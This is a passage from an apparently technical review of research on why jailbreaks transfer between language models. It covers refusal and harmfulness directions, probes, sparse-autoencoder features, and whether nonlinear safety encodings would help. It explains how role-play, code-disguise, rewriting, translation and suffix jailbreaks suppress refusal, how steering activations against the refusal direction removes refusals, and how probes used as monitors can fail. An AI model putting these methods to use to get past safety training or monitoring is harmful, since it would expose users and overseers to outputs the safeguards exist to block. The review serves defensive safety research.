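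Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions' effects apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

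A reader of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that "No" is not a refusal to answer here. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may work shallowly, by making words typical of refusals more likely. If so, the direction could favour "No" regardless of whether the model encodes the request as harmful, so the unchanged answers are weaker evidence than the changed ones.

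Jailbreaks can affect the harmfulness and refusal signals separately. In *HARC* (2026), a role-play jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, and an attack that disguises requests as computer code suppressed both. A third attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, pushed the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal direction was active. This result is hard to reconcile with the threshold account, under which a jailbreak that leaves the refusal direction active should fail. Both signals became strong again during the replies to the role-play and rewriting attacks, but by then the model had begun to comply.

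Harmful requests in less common languages can also get past refusal even when the model's activations distinguish them from harmless ones. In *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra translated 385 harmful requests and matched harmless versions into 17 other languages and tested three models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of plain translations rose from about 8% in the most widely used languages to over 70% in the less common ones. Yet linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in all but the rarest languages.

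Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models often represent a request's harmfulness, but that this representation has too small a component along the refusal direction to cause a refusal. This explanation of jailbreaks is entirely linear, but it needs two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. It also assumes that the representation found with probes affects the models' behaviour.

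Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct test of whether harm signals cause refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) identified features that affected refusal for seven kinds of harmful request. It treated the features common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Reversing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama 3.1 8B. Reversing a much larger random set of features weakened them by 5% and 19%, respectively.

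They also compared jailbreaks that reword harmful requests to look innocent with plain versions of the same requests. The table gives the average percentage reduction in feature strength.

| | Refusal features, Gemma | Refusal features, Llama | Harm features, Gemma | Harm features, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 73 | 40 | 49 | 10 |
| Failed jailbreaks | 18 | 10 | 30 | 5 |

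In Llama, successful jailbreaks suppressed refusal much more than harm, as Zhao and colleagues would expect. In Gemma they suppressed both considerably.

Yeo and colleagues then trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on successful jailbreaks. Because the model had answered these jailbreaks, they counted a probe as correct if it classed them as harmless. A linear probe on Llama's full activations was correct only 3% of the time. It classed nearly all the jailbreaks as harmful, so the activations still carried a linearly readable sign of harm when Llama complied. A probe that used only the refusal features was correct 66% of the time.

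These studies can't settle whether the encoding is linear, because a sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of fixed directions. Yeo and colleagues also considered only features that were already well aligned with the refusal direction. The features can still interact in nonlinear ways. Joad and colleagues report that *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues) found features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. Removing one feature may have little effect because another takes over.

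One direction could still be enough to control refusal. If several signals of harm feed into a common refusal signal near the end of the prompt, removing that common signal prevents refusal whichever harm signal triggered it. A jailbreak can suppress refusal too, but it can also work by hiding the harm or weakening the link between harm and refusal. If two models have matching refusal directions but recognise harm in different ways, they could therefore share jailbreaks that suppress refusal but not those that hide harm.

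### Is there evidence for a nonlinear encoding?

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is nonlinear. They collected activations for harmful and harmless prompts from six small models in three families, then reduced the activations to a few dimensions using three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

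The separation score runs from 0, when the two groups overlap completely, to about −1, when they are very strongly separated. The nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, separated the groups better than PCA, a linear method, in all six models. For Qwen2 1.5B, the best scores across layers were −0.44 with PCA, −0.71 with t-SNE and −0.89 with UMAP.

But a single direction could separate the groups even when the PCA score is poor, because PCA doesn't take into account which prompts are harmful. Suppose harmful requests lie at (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones at (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Reducing these to one dimension with PCA keeps the first coordinate, which mixes the groups completely, and discards the second, which separates them perfectly. A linear probe would have been a better comparison.

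The good scores of the nonlinear methods are also hard to interpret. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which t-SNE shows two clear clusters even though the original points are all nearly the same distance apart. Hildebrandt and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so differences in style may account for some of the separation. They did not change any activations to see whether the structure in their plots affects refusal.

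*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser et al., 2024, revised 2025) provides better evidence because it includes interventions. The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained three types of probe to predict from the activation at the last prompt token whether an attempt would succeed: a linear probe, a small neural network with eight hidden units, and a small transformer.

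On new examples of known attacks, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Linear and nonlinear probes differed only modestly. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful attack methods, leaving out one at a time. Mean accuracy on the method left out was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training, was the exception, and all the probes did better on it.

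Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. The probes may instead have learned to recognise the jailbreak methods, whose success rates varied widely. The median rate across methods was 2% to 26%, depending on the model, and the highest was above 90% on Ministral. A probe that identified the method could therefore predict success fairly well without detecting what caused it, but it could not do this for a new method. Under either explanation, linear and nonlinear probes both failed to generalise to new methods, so the failure is evidence of variety among jailbreaks, not of nonlinearity.

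The case for nonlinearity depends on the interventions. With the linear probe, Kirch and colleagues added the same multiple of one fixed direction to every activation. With a nonlinear probe, they moved each activation in small steps along the probe's gradient until the probe's output approached a target, so both the direction and the distance could vary. They tested both methods on 100 plain harmful requests and kept only settings that preserved the model's general knowledge. The small neural network probe was best at both increasing and preventing harmful answers, and nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers when used as an attack.

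This shows that its gradients pointed towards changes that affect the model's behavior, but it doesn't prove that the model itself encodes safety nonlinearly. In the earlier example, where the model refuses if x or y is above 3, it would refuse requests at (4, 0) and (0, 4) and answer those at (0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5). No straight line separates the refusals from the answers, so a nonlinear probe would be more accurate than a linear one, even though the model encodes both x and y linearly.

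The interventions also differed in more than linearity, because the nonlinear method adjusted the distance for each activation and had more settings to tune. The transformer probe was also nonlinear and had the same advantages, but it was less effective than the small neural network. A fairer test would give the linear probe the same target and let it adjust the distance while keeping its direction fixed. If the small network still did better, the best direction would probably depend on the starting activation. To show that refusal itself is nonlinear, and not only the rule for combining several linear signals, researchers would also have to rule out that a fixed set of directions explains the results equally well.

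## Would nonlinear safety encodings make transfer less likely?

There is only weak evidence that today's models encode refusal nonlinearly, but a developer could try to train a model that does. If jailbreaks transfer because models are linear, they should transfer to such a model less often.

A developer could try to make safety encodings nonlinear by making the model's output curve more sharply as the input changes, or by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations. The experiments on image classifiers mostly concern curvature, while the main experiment on language models concerns the refusal direction.

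### How curvature affects a transferred attack

The first-order formula for transfer leaves out curvature. For a smooth target model, the exact change in the score that an attacker is trying to raise is

change in score = first-order gain + ½ × c × ε²

where ε is the length of the step and c is the curvature at some point along it, which can be positive or negative. If the size of the curvature never exceeds β, the last term can take away at most ½βε². The attack is therefore certain to transfer if

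first-order gain > margin + ½βε²

where the margin is how far the score has to rise to change the target's decision.

In the earlier example of two linear classifiers with a cosine of 0.3, a step of length 1 raised the target's score by 0.3, which was enough to overcome a margin of 0.2. Suppose the target now curves, with β = 0.3. The score might rise by only 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the attack would fail. If the target curves the other way, the score could rise by as much as 0.45, more than twice the margin. No step length guarantees success, because the smallest possible rise, 0.3ε − 0.15ε², is never above 0.15.

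Curvature can also make an attack succeed when it would fail on a linear target. With a cosine of 0.1, the first-order gain is 0.1, but favorable curvature could raise the total to 0.25.

Curvature makes transfer less certain, but not necessarily less common. Its effect depends largely on whether the two models curve in the same way. An attacker who searches on the source model will tend to find steps along which that model's curvature helps the attack. If the target curves the same way along those steps, its curvature helps too. If the target's curvature is unrelated to the source's, it will hurt about as often as it helps, and the attacker can rely only on the first-order gain.

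### Shared curves and unrelated lines

Two models can share every jailbreak without being linear. In the ring example from the first section, harmless requests lie at a distance of 1 from the centre and harmful ones at a distance of 2. Suppose one model computes the distance and refuses above 1.5, while another computes the squared distance and refuses above 2.25. Neither has a refusal direction, but any input that jailbreaks one also jailbreaks the other.

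But two linear models may share no jailbreaks within an attacker's reach. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x and y. The first model refuses when x is above 0, and the second refuses when y is above 0. A harmful request lies at (1, 1), and an attacker can move it by up to 1.2. Moving it to (−0.1, 1) jailbreaks the first model, but the second still refuses. To jailbreak both, the attacker would have to bring both numbers down to 0, a distance of about 1.41, which is over the limit.

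An attacker who could move the request further could jailbreak both models at once by moving it diagonally. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that linear classifiers that separate the same data always have shared adversarial directions like this one. But an attacker who can see only the first model has no reason to move diagonally, since changing x alone jailbreaks that model with a shorter step.

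Tramèr and colleagues described a similar case in their study of the directions that image classifiers share. If two models learn from separate parts of the input, an attack built on one should not transfer to the other, but an attack built on a model that uses the whole input should still fool both. In their experiment with altered digits, a linear and a quadratic model relied on different evidence, and attacks on one did not transfer to the other. An attacker had to combine the two attacks to fool both models.

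So changing how a language model's activations encode refusal may do nothing to stop text jailbreaks from transferring. Gupta and colleagues' proof implies that a nonlinear encoding can reduce transfer only if it also changes how the model responds to the attacker's text.

Two safe models have to agree on most ordinary requests, but developers have some room to make them respond differently to a meaningless suffix. Making models more different might therefore reduce transfer more for suffixes than for role-plays, which use ordinary language that every assistant has to understand.

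### Image classifiers built to be less linear

In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a less linear model, a shallow RBF network, which recognises a class only near stored points and gives low scores everywhere else. Attacked digits fooled it 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a linear classifier under the same limit on each pixel's change. The RBF network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits, so a user could have discarded most of the mistakes. However, its mistakes often matched a maxout network's.

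They also tested several models on images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, the linear classifier on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

The RBF network did well here because of how it treats unfamiliar inputs, not simply because it is nonlinear. A safety system that answers only requests close to known harmless ones would refuse a request with a strange suffix, but it would also refuse many unusual but harmless requests. A system that refuses only requests close to known harmful ones would be just as nonlinear, but an attacker could evade it by moving away from those requests in almost any direction.

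*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) tested how attacks transfer to and from a more nonlinear classifier. The classifier, a dense associative memory, stores 2,000 patterns and measures how well an image matches each one. It raises each positive match to a power n, ignores the negative ones, and combines the results into a score for each class.

A higher power gives more weight to the best match. Suppose one pattern has a match of 1 and many others have a match of 0.8. With n = 2, each weaker match counts for 0.64, so two of them outweigh the best one. With n = 30, each counts for about 0.0012, so it would take more than 800 of them to outweigh the best one.

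Models with a small n are equivalent to ordinary ReLU networks. Krotov and Hopfield trained four models on handwritten digits, with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30, and all four misclassified less than 2% of ordinary test images. To attack a model, Krotov and Hopfield changed each image gradually until the model's answer flipped. Attacks built on the two small-n models could fool other small-n models but rarely fooled the n = 30 model, which still classified 97% of the images correctly. However, attacks built on the n = 30 model did transfer to the small-n models.

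This is the best evidence that a more nonlinear target can resist transfer, but differences in attack size may explain part of the result. Each attack stopped just past the source model's boundary. Crossing that boundary took only a faint speckle on the small-n models, while on the n = 30 model it produced images that looked like blends of two digits. Krotov and Hopfield point out that people would misread many of those blends too. A larger change built on a small-n model might have transferred to the n = 30 model, but the experiment did not test this.

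Krotov and Hopfield also replaced the ReLUs in an ordinary network with steeper activation functions. The network became more robust, but not as robust as the full associative memory, so they concluded that other parts of their training method also mattered. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) likewise warns that the robustness of these memories does not automatically extend to other networks with high-power activations. All of Krotov and Hopfield's evidence comes from small images of digits.

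Charles and colleagues proved that a similar asymmetry can occur between simple networks. Adversarial directions for two-layer ReLU networks transfer to linear classifiers, but the reverse need not hold. They took this to suggest that attacks on more complex models are more likely to transfer. But Demontis and colleagues found that, in practice, attacks on simpler source models transfer better on average. The two results may be compatible, because models can share a direction that an attacker's search doesn't find.

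### When curvature only hides the gradient

Some defences accidentally make a network's error surface curve sharply. Developers often use one-step attacks for adversarial training because they take little computing time. The network can then do well in training either by becoming robust or by developing an error surface that bends near each image so that a single gradient no longer leads to a strong attack.

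In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found this bending in Inception v3, a large image classifier. They compared the changes made by a one-step attack with those made by a many-step attack, which recomputes the gradient at each step. The average cosine between the two changes was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network also had larger gradients, so a flat surface does not explain why the one-step attack failed.

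The table shows the percentage of attacked photographs that each network misclassified. Inception v4 is a separate network without adversarial training.

| Target | Attack built on the target itself | Attack built on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.6 | 43.8 |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 26.6 | 36.3 |

Adversarial training reduced the error rate by 43 percentage points under direct attack but by only 7.5 under transferred attack. After the training, attacks from an unrelated network worked better than attacks built on the target itself. The sharp curvature lay close to each image, so an attack whose direction came from another network could move past it. An attacker could also avoid it by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

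Researchers call this gradient masking. The network's gradients no longer help an attacker, but there are still adversarial examples near its inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes only a little. In the direction of an attack on an ordinary digit classifier, the classifier's boundary was on average 0.63 from that of an adversarially trained network, compared with 0.32 from that of a network without adversarial training. On average, their attacks were still more than long enough to cross both boundaries.

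Gradient masking was common among early defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They defeated six completely and the other partially, mostly with new direct attacks rather than transferred ones. For example, if a defence included a step with no useful gradient, they replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

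They also listed signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. One is that attacks built without the target's gradient succeed more often than those built with it. Another is that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. A developer who proposes a nonlinear safety encoding should check for both, because a failed gradient search on the new model would be little evidence of whether jailbreaks from other models still work.

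Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed training a network on attacks built against other, fixed networks, which it can't weaken by distorting its own gradient. This made the network more robust to transferred attacks, and one of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. The method does not require the network to be more nonlinear.

### Smooth models with different gradients

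Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, studied how curvature and gradient alignment together limit transfer. For attacks that aim at one particular wrong answer, they proved that

probability of transfer ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary inputs, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen answer before the attack. B is an upper limit on the size of their gradients, S is the highest cosine between the gradients at any input, and β is the limit on curvature. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

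Suppose L₁ and L₂ are both 0.05, ℓ is 2, B is 0.5 and ε is 1. If the models are quite smooth, with β = 0.1, at most 11% of attacks can transfer when the gradients are perfectly aligned and at most 10% when they are perpendicular. Raising β to 0.8 increases the limit for perpendicular gradients to 29%. In this example, greater smoothness lowers the limit much more than perpendicular gradients do.

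Yang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the transfer rate, and that bound falls as curvature increases. More curvature therefore widens the range of possible transfer rates in both directions, as it did for the single attack at the start of this section, so the higher upper limit doesn't mean that more attacks will transfer.

If models aren't smooth, perpendicular gradients give little protection, because two models' decision boundaries can almost coincide even when their gradients are perpendicular nearly everywhere. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that Yanpei Liu and colleagues found perpendicular gradients but similar boundaries in large image classifiers. This may be why attacks in their study transferred easily unless they aimed for a specific wrong answer.

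Yang and colleagues then trained groups of image classifiers with two penalties, one for similar gradients and one for large gradients anywhere near a training image, to make the networks smoother. Using only the first penalty gave protection that disappeared when the attacker took more steps. A group trained this way on small colour photographs classified 56.1% of them correctly after a one-step attack, but none after a many-step attack of the same size. With both penalties, the figures were 44.2% and 15.1%.

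The smoothed group also resisted attacks built on other networks. With each pixel's change limited to 0.4 on handwritten digits, it classified more than 85% of the images correctly, compared with 20.2% for the next best method tested. Part of this improvement probably comes from smaller gradients, which make a network harder to fool with any attack, rather than from differences between models. But attacks also transferred less between networks within a smoothed group than within most of the other groups.

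This is compatible with the finding that smoother source models produce attacks that transfer better, because smoothness makes transfer depend more on whether the models' gradients are aligned. Two smooth models will share many attacks if their gradients are aligned and few if their gradients are perpendicular. Independently trained models usually have some alignment, so smoothing only the source tends to help the attacker.

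These results suggest that developers who want less transfer should make their models smoother and more different from one another, not more nonlinear. Coordinating this between companies would be hard, because Yang and colleagues trained all the networks in a group together and compared their gradients at every step, and competing developers don't have that access to each other's models. They could compare their own model with open ones, which many attackers use to build jailbreaks, but gradients aren't directly comparable between language models with different vocabularies.

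### Language models with a weaker refusal direction

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) altered chat models to make refusal less linear. They had observed that abstract concepts such as emotion separate more clearly along a direction in models whose activations have more dimensions, so they reasoned that compressing the activations should make it harder for one direction to control refusal.

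They tried two alterations. The first, Bottleneck, adds a step after an early layer that compresses each activation to half as many numbers and then expands it again. The second, FJLT, is named after the mathematical transform it uses and compresses the vectors that one attention head in each layer uses to compute its attention scores. They then fine-tuned the altered models on a few hundred harmful requests paired with refusals. For Bottleneck, they also included harmless requests with ordinary answers.

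The table gives their results, as percentages, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The "fine-tuned only" model had the same extra refusal training as the FJLT model but no compression. They did not include this model in the suffix test.

| | Ordinary | Fine-tuned only | FJLT | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, no attack | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Harmful requests refused after shifting activations against the refusal direction | 3 | 66 | 94 | 95 |
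| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction | 7 | 47 | 96 | 97 |
| Success rate of adversarial suffixes | 42 | – | 53 | 43 |
| Harmless requests refused, no attack | 0 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| Simple maths problems solved | 24.3 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 21.1 |

Both alterations stopped nearly all the attacks on the refusal direction, and extra refusal training alone explains only part of this. But neither made adversarial suffixes less successful. Their higher success rate with FJLT could be due to chance. If the test used 100 requests, as the main refusal tests did, the gap of 11 percentage points would be only about one and a half times its standard error.

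The suffixes didn't fail, so either they do more than move activations along the refusal direction, or the alterations left that direction with some influence, or both. Suffixes may well work through other directions, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several that control refusal. The original kind of direction also kept some of its influence. Adding it to the activations raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 30% in the Bottleneck model and from 28% to 63% in the FJLT model.

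It is also unclear whether the altered models encode safety nonlinearly. Teo and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests overlapped more in PCA plots of the activations, and that linear probes on the last layer told them apart less accurately. The drop was clear for Llama and Gemma but slight for Qwen. Accuracy could have dropped because the encoding became nonlinear or because it became weaker in that layer. PCA plots can also miss a direction that separates the two groups.

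Their theoretical argument doesn't settle the question either. They derived a limit on how well linear rules can fit arbitrary labels, and this limit is proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. Halving the dimensions lowers the limit by about 29%, which seems too little to explain a rise in refusals from 3% to 95%. FJLT also doesn't reduce the number of dimensions in the activations, because it compresses only the vectors inside one attention head. Compression and retraining together may have changed the model in a way the theory doesn't describe.

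Another of their results suggests that a less linear encoding does not protect a model by itself. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters separated harmful and harmless requests along a direction less clearly than Llama 2 did. Yet shifting the Qwen model's activations against its refusal direction still reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests to 1%.

The suffix results give a success rate for each model, so they don't show how many jailbreaks the models share. The ordinary and Bottleneck models had nearly the same rates, 42% and 43%, but they could have been vulnerable to the same suffixes or to different ones. To find out, researchers could build suffixes on the ordinary model and try them on the Bottleneck model, then do the reverse. They would also need to test the model with extra refusal training but no compression, because any retraining might change which suffixes work.

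### What a nonlinear encoding would cost

The first drawback is that highly nonlinear networks are hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks from quadratic units, but every network nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its own training data. They described a tension between designing models that are easy to train because they are nearly linear and designing models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack. Better training methods may have eased this tension since 2014, and Krotov and Hopfield's more nonlinear models classified digits nearly as accurately as their less nonlinear ones. But language models are far larger, and their developers rely on components that are easy to train.

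The alterations to language models also damaged other abilities, and the amount of damage was hard to predict. FJLT left Llama 2 almost unable to solve simple maths problems. Bottleneck did little harm to Llama 2, but it cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the same problems from 82.0% to 27.8%. Bottleneck also protected the Qwen model poorly. The model refused only 23% of harmful requests when the researchers shifted its activations against the refusal direction.

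A nonlinear encoding could also make models harder to monitor. A linear probe can check a model's activations for signs of harm using little compute, and Yeo and colleagues' results for Llama suggest that it can work even when the model fails to refuse. Teo and colleagues took lower probe accuracy as a sign of a safer encoding, but it would also make this monitoring less reliable. Developers could switch to nonlinear probes, but those that Kirch and colleagues trained also generalised poorly to new kinds of jailbreak.
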